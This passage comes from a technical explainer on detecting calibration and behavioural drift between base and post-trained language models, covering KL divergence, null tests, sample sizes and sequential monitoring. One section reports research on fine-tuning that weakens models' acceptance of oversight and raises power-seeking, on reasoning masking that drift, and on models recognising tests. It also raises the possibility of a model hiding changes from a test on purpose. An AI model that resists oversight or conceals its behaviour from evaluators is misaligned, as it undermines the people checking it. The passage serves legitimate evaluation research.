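The comparisons with base models also fall short of the specification for Heron 8B. Base models received worked examples, while instruction-tuned models received instructions and reasoned step by step. On MMLU, the base models answered without reasoning, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from reasoning rather than from what the model learned. The researchers also left TruthfulQA out of every comparison with a base model, because worked examples would bias it. Their figures for base models therefore measure knowledge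 and skills, not whether post-training made a model more truthful.

### The same count for confidence

Harmon and colleagues counted right and wrong answers only. A drift test could extend their method to confidence, though they don't propose this, by reporting each model's average confidence in the four groups of questions. The 1,000 questions might give these invented figures:

| Group | Questions | Base confidence | Deployed confidence |
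|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 600 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Right, then wrong | 100 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, then right | 120 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Wrong both times | 180 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The base model's average confidence is 0.70, equal to its accuracy, while the deployed model's is 0.87 with an accuracy of 0.72. On the 100 lost answers, confidence rose by 0.25 even though the answers became wrong, so users would get no warning. If confidence had fallen to 0.40, they could have known which answers to double-check.

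These group averages can't replace a calibration score, since even a calibrated model is confident in some wrong answers. Comparing the two models' averages is more informative than looking at either alone. A tester could also count newly confident mistakes, which are questions that the deployed model gets wrong with at least 90% confidence and the base model did not. These mistakes are the closest equivalent of forgetting. Because both models answer the same questions, pairing their results makes it easier to tell a real change from chance.

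### KL divergence in two directions

Unlike these counts, KL divergence needs no answer key. If bᵢ and dᵢ are the probabilities that the base and deployed models give to option i, the two directions are:

forward KL = Σᵢ bᵢ × log(bᵢ / dᵢ)

reverse KL = Σᵢ dᵢ × log(dᵢ / bᵢ)

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Forward and reverse KL are both 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities. Forward KL is large when the deployed model assigns almost no probability to an answer that was likely under the base model. Reverse KL is large when the deployed model often gives an answer that was unlikely under the base model.

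Suppose the base model gives A and B 50% each and the deployed model gives A 99%. Forward KL is 1.61 nats, but reverse KL is only 0.64. If the deployed model gave B no probability, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would rise only to 0.69. A model can therefore lose most of its variety with only a small increase in reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilize reinforcement learning, tracks both directions for this reason.

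Nobody can list every possible reply, so testers sample whole replies and average the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Sampling from the deployed model gives an estimate of reverse KL, and sampling from the base model gives forward KL. A published KL figure means little without the direction, the prompts and the length of the replies, since the total grows with length as differences at each token add up.

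Developers often use reverse KL as a penalty in reinforcement learning, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the best solution is well known. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

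This penalty limits overconfidence but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30% on a group of questions it can't tell apart, and A is right on 70% of them and B on the rest. Without a penalty, the best policy is to answer A every time. With β = 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 78%, and with β = 0.1 it gives A 99%.

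A low penalty in a training log also doesn't prove that a model has stayed near its base, because the penalty measures distance from a reference model that has often already been fine-tuned. *ARMOR* resets the reference during training to the best model so far.

### RL's Razor

The best-known evidence that KL predicts a loss of ability comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured its accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on those benchmarks hardly fell as the model learned the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar results on the new task, but its benchmark accuracy fell much more.

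To find out why, they built a toy version that they could train to completion, in which a small network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. Forward KL from the original network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and the best measure of change in the network's internal numbers for 58%. In the language models, forward KL accounted for 71%.

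Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would rarely have written. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned the toy network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original outputs, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Distance from the original model therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

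Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting and smaller KL with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across its models was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill despite its larger KL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning was more prone to forgetting, especially when the model that wrote the examples was unlike the one learning from them, but one model trained with supervised fine-tuning beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science test. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference, which also weighs against a general rule, although their models differed in much more than the training method.

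For epistemic drift, the starting model and the outcome measured matter more than these disagreements. Shenfeld and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, so their "base" had already been trained beyond pretraining. They measured forgetting as a drop in average accuracy, in which newly correct answers can offset lost ones, and they did not measure calibration.

### Few tokens change, but they matter

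An average KL can also hide where in a reply the models differ. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, DAPO and SimpleRL. They measured how much each version's next-token probabilities differed from the original model's at each token in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it can't exceed 0.693 nats and still works when one model gives a token zero probability.

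The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions. Even where the divergence was high, the trained model's preferred token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

These few changes accounted for the difference in accuracy. The researchers had the base model generate solutions but inserted the SimpleRL model's choice at some of the positions where the two models differed. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the level of the SimpleRL model itself. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's solutions brought accuracy back down to 8%.

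Reinforcement learning could change a model's confidence substantially without producing what Meng and colleagues count as high divergence. If a token's probability rises from 72% to 99%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.09, just below their threshold of 0.1. In their main analysis, the measured divergence would be zero, because they kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, which leaves the same single token in both cases. They again found few large changes when they repeated the analysis on fuller distributions, but a rise of this size in a final answer could still badly damage calibration.

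### Why distance is not drift

KL divergence doesn't measure whether a model has moved toward or away from the truth. Suppose a base model gives a true statement a probability of 0.5. One post-trained version raises this to 0.8, and another lowers it to 0.2. Both versions have the same KL divergence from the base model on whether the statement is true, even though only the first became more accurate.

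| | Probability of the true statement | Reverse KL from base | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Improved version | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| Damaged version | 0.2 | 0.193 | 1.609 |

Both versions are equally far from the base model, and their forward KL is also the same. But log loss falls by about two thirds in one and more than doubles in the other.

A change in wording can also raise reverse KL more than a change in belief does. In the earlier example of a model that learns to reply "Paris" instead of using three different wordings, reverse KL is 1.10 nats, more than five times that of the damaged version, even though the answer was correct before and after the change.

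*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these effects. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability q and the trained model with probability z, reverse KL is the sum of three parts:

- the KL between the two chances of being right, z and q
- z times the KL between the models' right answers
- (1 − z) times the KL between their wrong answers

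The paper uses this split to design a better training penalty, but a tester with an answer key could use it to measure how much of a distance comes from a change in the chance of being right. In the "Paris" example, none of the distance does, because all 1.10 nats come from the change among right answers. In the true-statement example, all 0.193 nats do. This part of the distance doesn't show whether the model improved or declined, so the tester still has to check whether z is higher or lower than q.

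### Using KL to choose where to look

KL does limit how much an option's probability can differ between the two models. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference can be at most √(KL/2). For a KL of 0.193, the limit is 0.31, close to the actual change of 0.30. A very small KL on a set of questions therefore rules out a large average change in confidence on those questions when they are asked in the same format.

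A small KL divergence between two models doesn't rule out changed answers. If the base model prefers A to B by 51% to 49% and the deployed model prefers B by the same margin, the answer flips at a KL of only 0.0008. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that such flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, so quadrupling the KL roughly doubles the number of flips. That result concerns compressed models, and post-training may behave differently because it pushes probabilities in chosen directions.

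The pharmacy could use KL to decide which answers to look up first. It would run Heron 8B and its base model on thousands of unlabeled questions in plain text, calculate KL over the four options, and average it by topic. KL also picks up changes among the options the deployed model didn't choose, which the gap in confidence misses. Suppose the average is 0.005 nats for questions about storing medicines and 0.30 for children's doses. On storage, the average change in any option's probability is at most five percentage points. The pharmacist's time would be better spent on children's doses, where counting lost and gained answers against an answer key would show whether post-training had helped.

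## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the pharmacist finishes checking the questions about children's doses, and Heron 8B's Brier score on them is 0.03 worse than its base model's. Post-training may have caused the difference, or it may be noise. Another set of questions could have shown a difference of 0.01, or an improvement. If confidence comes from sampled answers, even the same questions would give a slightly different figure if run again. The pharmacy needs to know how large a difference to expect when nothing has changed.

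### The prime number test

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early example of how easily a drift test can mislead. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In its first results, the March version of GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

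*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply on a technology blog, attributed the result to a change in the model's default guess, a simpler explanation than lost ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. On 500 composite numbers, the March version still almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite".

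Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably matters too. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many had an obvious factor such as 2 or 5, whereas the blog's test left out numbers with a factor below 30. A model that recognizes even numbers and otherwise guesses "prime" would do much better on the random composites than on the blog's. Asking ten times as many questions would not have settled this, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for how the composites were chosen.

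The same study includes an early example of a null test, a comparison of two samples from the same model. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of its June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than the model's randomness would explain.

### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a much fuller test, modeled on how a laboratory checks a scale before trusting it. He adapted it from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), his method for checking whether running a model more efficiently makes its answers worse. The newer instrument measures dispositions, such as whether a model accepts human oversight. Kaplan doesn't propose using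 it to measure a model's calibration, but its parts would be useful in any drift test.

The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Both had already been through post-training, so the results concern later fine-tuning and not the whole change since pretraining. Kaplan used three sets of questions:

- 30 on self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, in six wordings each
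- 30 on oversight, which test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, also in six wordings each
- 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in one wording each

A separate language model, the judge, labels each reply. The score is the share of replies labeled "aligned", meaning they give the acceptable response to that question.

To see whether the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan created changes of known size. He fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The share ran from 0% to 100% in eleven steps for Qwen and was 0%, 75%, 90% or 100% for Llama. He also fine-tuned both models on financial advice that was either all prudent or all risky. He compared each medical version with the same model fine-tuned only on correct medical advice, because even harmless fine-tuning can change behavior. Llama's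 refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice alone. If Kaplan had compared the harmful versions with the original model, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful answers too.

For the null test, each version answered every question twice. Two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points across 40 versions and settings. Two of the 40 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

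Kaplan then separated noise in the judge's labels from randomness in the models' replies. When the judge labeled the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In six comparisons on self-interest, labeling accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

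He also argues that the judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores both versions. They do if the judge adds the same error to both scores, but a judge that misses some bad replies makes drift look smaller. In a separate check, Kaplan's judge recognized only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful. If the true share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 60%, a judge with that detection rate would report a rise to about 46%.

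The smallest change the instrument could reliably detect depended on the model and the questions. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Most of the difference arises because replies vary less when a model is nearly always aligned. On harmful requests, with only 35 questions, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

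A report of "no drift" should also include the largest change that remains plausible. Kaplan takes the 90% confidence interval for the change and reports whichever end is farther from zero. With reasoning on, the interval for Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers was −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a change of more than about 3 points is unlikely. For Llama trained on correct advice, compared with the original model, the interval was −8.6 to +4.2 points. Neither result is significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a change of 5 points.

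The study has clear weaknesses. Most training mixtures have only one training run, and the check on the judge was small, with Kaplan labeling 20 replies and an AI assistant labeling 60. Still, readers can judge how far to trust each figure, which is rarely possible when a report gives only two percentages.

### Reasoning hid the change

The table shows how far the self-interest score moved from that of the version trained on correct advice, in percentage points.

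| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models' answers changed steadily as the harmful share grew. Their internal activity also changed steadily. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, an internal measure associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the model trained only on harmful answers.

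Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, although this limit usually cut the model off before it finished. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning also brings every version close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this ceiling effect can't account for most of a 30-point change.

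The limit of about 3 points at 75% harmful was correct only for the setting Kaplan had tested, so testers should run a model that can reason both with and without reasoning, and also at any shorter reasoning limit that users will have. Under the Heron 8B specification, the model answers with a letter without reasoning. This test might catch a change that reasoning would hide, but it can't measure the model's calibration when it reasons first. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides a loss of calibration in the same way.

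How a test handles unfinished replies also matters. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and later results suggested that this had hidden some of the drift. In a calibration test, discarding unfinished replies could raise a model's measured accuracy, just as leaving out refused questions can.

### Why six wordings are not six questions

If a model doesn't know the dose of a medicine, it will probably get the question wrong however the pharmacist phrases it. Six wordings of one question therefore give much less information than six unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a test with 250 arithmetic problems, each given in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 0.86 percentage points. Accounting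 for the repeated problems nearly doubled it, to 1.62.

With m wordings per question and a correlation of r between their results, the wordings are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent questions. If r is 0.6, the three wordings in the Heron specification are worth 3/2.2, or about 1.4 questions. Counting them as three would make the standard error too small by a third. The simplest remedy is to average the results over the wordings of each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Kaplan did the equivalent by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their wordings.

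Pairing has the opposite effect, since it makes a comparison more precise at no extra cost. If both models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to hurt both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the shared difficulty. The variance of the difference on a question is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the last term grows with how closely the two models' scores rise and fall together.

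The invented base model and the overconfident Model B from the earlier calibration example show how much pairing can help. The variance of the squared errors behind their Brier scores is 0.035 for the base model and 0.103 for Model B. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference would be the sum, 0.138. When both give the same answers to the same questions, it is only 0.069, so a paired test needs about half as many questions per model.

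### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. In a paired test, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at 5% significance, since a result must lie at least that many standard errors from zero to count. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that a true change of size d will pass that line in 80% of tests.

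To detect a change of 0.03 in the Brier score when s is 0.3:

n = 2.8² × 0.3² / 0.03² = 784 questions

An s of 0.3 is a plausible starting point, because the paired differences for the base model and Model B have a standard deviation of 0.26. The true value of s could be higher if many answers switch between right and wrong, so a tester should first estimate it from a small trial. Miller gets 969 questions in a similar example, but he uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences when his assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected answer is 727.

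Using one wording for each of Heron's 2,000 questions, the pharmacy could detect a change of about 0.019. But if only 200 of them concern children's doses, it could reliably detect a change on that topic only if the change were at least 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the observed change of 0.03 would run from about −0.01 to 0.07, which is too wide to show that post-training did any harm. The pharmacy would need about 600 more questions on children's doses to reliably detect a change of 0.03.

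Changes in the rate of rare events take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. A test for mistakes that a model has newly become confident about could easily require samples of that size.

Some of the noise is avoidable. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for paired and clustered comparisons, notes that when a model samples its answers, its scores can differ between runs by more than the published gap between two models. Miller recommends reading the answer probabilities directly where possible, which removes this noise. Otherwise, testers can average several samples per question. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more stable, because this changes the behavior under test.

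### Adapting the test to calibration

The "calibration and disclosure" category in Kaplan's preliminary run covered whether a model admits its limits and avoids inventing references, but did not compare confidence with accuracy. The run still shows how an average can hide a drop in one category. Across seven categories, the fully harmful version's overall score didn't change significantly, even though its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

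If confidence comes from sampled answers, the tester can do the null test for calibration by running the same model twice, as Kaplan did. If it comes from answer probabilities, a second run should give nearly identical figures and will mostly reveal faults in the setup, such as a different server or prompt. The choice of questions still adds uncertainty, which the tester has to estimate from how much the paired differences vary.

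Adjusting the temperature is an easy way to create a change of known size. On a two-option question, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raises a confidence of 80% to 85% without changing the answer. A test that can't detect this added overconfidence is unlikely to detect an equally large change from post-training. This checks only the scoring and the number of questions. Checking whether the questions cover the subjects that training affects would require fine-tuned models like Kaplan's.

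Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 0.07 with 200 answers and 0.02 with 2,000. The first figure is as large as the rise in ECE that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

A tester can allow for this by shuffling the results. For each question, a program randomly decides whether to swap the two models' results. It must swap all wordings of a question together. The program then recalculates the difference in ECE across all questions. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a difference arises when the labels "base" and "deployed" mean nothing. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, ignoring sign, chance is an unlikely explanation.

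Formal tests can also check whether a single model is calibrated. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed one, *T-Cal*, that corrects the bias in a version of ECE based on squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. They show that a test can detect miscalibration only if accuracy changes smoothly enough with confidence. Any test can miss errors that alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence at very similar confidence levels.

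Testing each model separately for miscalibration doesn't establish drift. Suppose the base model is overconfident by 3 points, with a margin of error of 4, and the deployed model by 5 points with the same margin. Only the deployed model's overconfidence exceeds its margin of error, but the two models differ by just 2 points, which could well be chance.

A better approach is to describe each model's miscalibration with the same few numbers and compare them. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use the formula

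corrected odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ

A calibrated model has δ = 1 and γ = 1. If δ is 1 but γ is 0.5, answers given with 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) are right only 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1). Franck and colleagues estimated that an image classifier had a γ of 0.17, which is severe overconfidence. They did not study language models, but a tester could estimate δ and γ for the base and deployed models and calculate a margin of error for the change in each.

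Clinical prediction researchers use closely related measures called the calibration intercept and slope. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated data in which the number of deaths or other events changed over time. The intercept of a model that was never updated moved steadily away from its target, while its slope, discrimination and Brier score stayed close to those of updated models. Someone who checked only the Brier score could have missed the drift.

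### Checking again after every update

A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the pharmacy may want to repeat its test every week. At 5% significance, 52 independent tests of an unchanged model have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm. False alarms can lead to harmful corrections. In the clinical simulation, when nothing had changed, the updated models ended up worse calibrated than the one that was not updated.

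Franck and colleagues adapt a method used in industrial quality control and the monitoring of surgical outcomes. The method keeps a running total of the evidence that a model has become miscalibrated in a chosen way. Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether answers with 90% confidence are now right only 75% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the evidence by 0.75/0.90, or 0.83, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. The method adds up the logarithms of these factors and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit based on simulations of a calibrated model.

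In their simulations, Franck and colleagues allowed a false alarm at 0.5% of time points. The average time to an alarm was 205 to 234 time points when the model was calibrated and 14 to 43 when it was miscalibrated. Their procedure first corrects the model's confidence so that it starts out calibrated. The pharmacy could do this for the current release of Heron 8B and then watch for further changes, but an alarm would not show how far that release had already moved from its base model.

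Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over the years. E-values can limit the chance of ever raising one. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies them to weather forecasts. They work like a fair bet against the model. The pharmacy starts with 1 unit and multiplies its total by 0.83 after each right answer and by 2.5 after each wrong one. If the model is right 90% of the time, the expected factor is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 2.5 ≈ 1, so the pharmacy can't expect to make money. The chance that its total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often it checks.

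This guarantee can make the test slow to notice a late change. If accuracy is 75% from the start, the winnings typically reach 20 after about 30 answers. But if the model is calibrated for its first 200 answers, the pharmacy will have lost nearly all its money by then, and detecting the same fault would take about 190 more answers. Franck and colleagues' method avoids this delay by resetting the total to zero. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the bet also needs a correction if the outcome of one answer arrives only after later answers have been given.

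*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the betting idea to compare two language models. Both models receive each new prompt, a program scores their replies, and a small neural network learns to bet on differences between the scores. The tester can set a tolerance so that small changes don't raise an alarm. The test was built to detect changes in behavior, but a tester could try using each answer's squared error as the score.

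Some monitoring methods use only recent data, so the tester has to choose how far back to go. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, explains that a short period reflects rapid changes but may contain too few cases, while a long one may react too slowly. The study used the latest 2,000 patients. A pharmacy that checks 50 answers a week would take 40 weeks to collect 2,000 answers, so it would do better to run a large fixed set of questions after each known update.

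### Familiar questions and recognizable tests

None of these statistics can show whether a model saw the test questions in training. If the questions were in the pretraining data, both models may benefit. If they were only in the post-training data, the deployed model may look more accurate and better calibrated than it would be on new questions, and a larger test from the same source would only make the false improvement look more certain.

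To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues tested code generation on the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, but the models were from March and June 2023, so their later training could still have included some of those solutions. For Heron 8B, the pharmacist could write new questions about long-established facts after the model's release and keep them private. If the deployed model beats its base on published questions but not on equally difficult new ones, it probably saw some of the published questions in post-training.

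A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Kaplan had two language models rate how much his questions resembled test questions, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests didn't show more or less drift than the others. That is mildly reassuring, but there were only 30 of them, and Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison.

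Kaplan also counted how often Qwen, in its reasoning, mentioned being tested. The original model and the versions trained on medical advice did so on 11% to 15% of questions. With 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, the figure rose to 75%, but the self-interest score hardly changed. Mentioning a test therefore doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. But a model that hides a change on purpose might not mention the test, and he did not study that case.

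A deployed model might hedge on exam-style questions but sound certain when a nurse asks the same thing in passing. The pharmacy could check this by collecting real questions from staff, removing personal details, and having a pharmacist find the correct answers. It could then compare Heron 8B's calibration on these questions and on exam-style questions about the same facts.

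## Which training steps move calibration and truthfulness

A test can show that a deployed model is worse calibrated than its base model without showing which stage of post-training caused it. If the developer saved a checkpoint after every stage, the simplest way to find out is to run the same test on each one. Suppose Heron 8B has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 as a base model, 0.06 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 0.17 after preference training and 0.14 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Preference training raised the error by 0.11, which equals the total rise because the changes from the other two stages canceled out.

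Each of these differences depends on the earlier training stages. Reinforcement learning may have lowered Heron's ECE only because preference training had left so much overconfidence to correct, or because it raised accuracy while confidence stayed the same. To learn what reinforcement learning does without preference training, the developer would have to train another copy that skips that stage. Researchers can separate these effects more clearly by starting several training runs from the same checkpoint and changing one thing in each.

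### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

The Apple group's argument implies that supervised fine-tuning should do little harm to calibration on text like its demonstrations, and their Mistral 7B comparison fits this. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning damages calibration on other kinds of questions. In their reliability diagrams for MMLU, instruction-tuned versions of several open models are visibly more overconfident than the base models.

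Their explanation concerns features, the internal numbers a model uses to represent a text. An earlier theorem sets an upper limit on a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data, and the limit is lower when the features vary independently. Two features that always rise and fall together give the model only one piece of evidence. Other studies had found that fine-tuning makes features less varied, so Huang and colleagues infer that it raises the limit. This is plausible, but a higher limit allows a larger error without necessarily producing one. The theorem also assumes idealized feature distributions, which real models may not have.

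They test label smoothing as a remedy. Ordinary fine-tuning sets a target probability of 1 for the demonstration's token at each position. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 takes a tenth of that probability and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary, so pushing a token's probability all the way to 1 no longer lowers the loss. The smoothed loss is not a proper score, because if a token is right 70% of the time, giving it a probability of about 63% minimizes the expected loss. Smoothing would therefore make a perfectly calibrated model underconfident.

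Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three sets of demonstrations, with and without smoothing. The table shows ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with it.

| Demonstrations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

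Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. It also helped on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. (For HellaSwag, the paper gives identical figures for Mistral and Gemma after training on Alpaca, which is probably a copying error.)

The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Without smoothing, Llama 3 8B's ECE was three times as high after fine-tuning on Alpaca as after fine-tuning on OpenHermes. These results don't support assigning supervised fine-tuning a single typical effect on calibration. Gemma's error was about 0.34 regardless of the demonstrations, but the table covers only fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from it how much of that error the base model already had.

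Smoothing helped much less in the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues explain this with a proof that a model with a large vocabulary and few features can't concentrate its probability as sharply, which leaves less overconfidence to correct. Gemma 2 2B has a very large vocabulary and few features, yet it gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's cap on its logits. But a cap shrinks large logits, which by their own formula should make extreme confidence harder to reach, so the exception remains unexplained.

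### Between the base weights and the released weights

Commercial models go through much more than one round of demonstrations. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) measured the effect of the whole process on seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 in the released ones. Accuracy rose in some models and fell in others, by three points at most. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. The calibration loss in these models therefore comes almost entirely from higher confidence.

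They then built models that lie between each pair. A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, and the base and released versions have the same number of them in the same arrangement, so a program can mix them:

mixed weights = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × released weights

The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the released model at λ = 1, and making it requires no further training. The main experiments followed a curve instead of a straight line, but the straight line gave similar results. The table below shows the scores for mixtures of Gemma 3 12B. The last column is IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum word count.

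| λ | ECE, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 0.024 | 42.4% | 19.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.173 | 44.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.352 | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 41.4% | 76.2% |
| 1 (released) | 0.533 | 39.8% | 77.1% |

Each increase of 0.1 in λ adds between 0.035 and 0.055 to the ECE up to λ = 0.9, and the last one adds 0.103. The error grows steadily as the weights move away from the base model, rather than jumping from near one parent model's level to near the other's. At λ = 0.1, it is already more than three times the base model's.

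This pattern doesn't hold on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an ECE of 0.198 there, and the mixture at λ = 0.9 had 0.074, so more than 60% of the rise from the base model must have come between λ = 0.9 and the full Instruct model. A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes in individual answers, since ECE averages over thousands of questions and the model's confidence could jump at a different point for each one.

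The mixtures also don't correspond to stages of training, and Gemma may never have passed through anything like the halfway model. Most of its calibration loss could have happened in the first few hundred steps of one stage. Only saved checkpoints can show when a change happened. The mixtures do show that a developer can recover some of the lost calibration without retraining, and some of them answer more accurately than either parent.

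Mixing also weakens other effects of post-training, some much faster than others. At λ = 0.9, Gemma 3 12B follows instructions almost as well as the released model and has a clearly lower ECE, but its safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, drops from 86.4 to 58.2. The base model scores 43.2, so giving it a tenth of the weight in the mixture removes about two thirds of the safety gain. Hu and colleagues therefore warn that anyone who uses a mixture must retest its safety.

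### Three ways to train a model to reason

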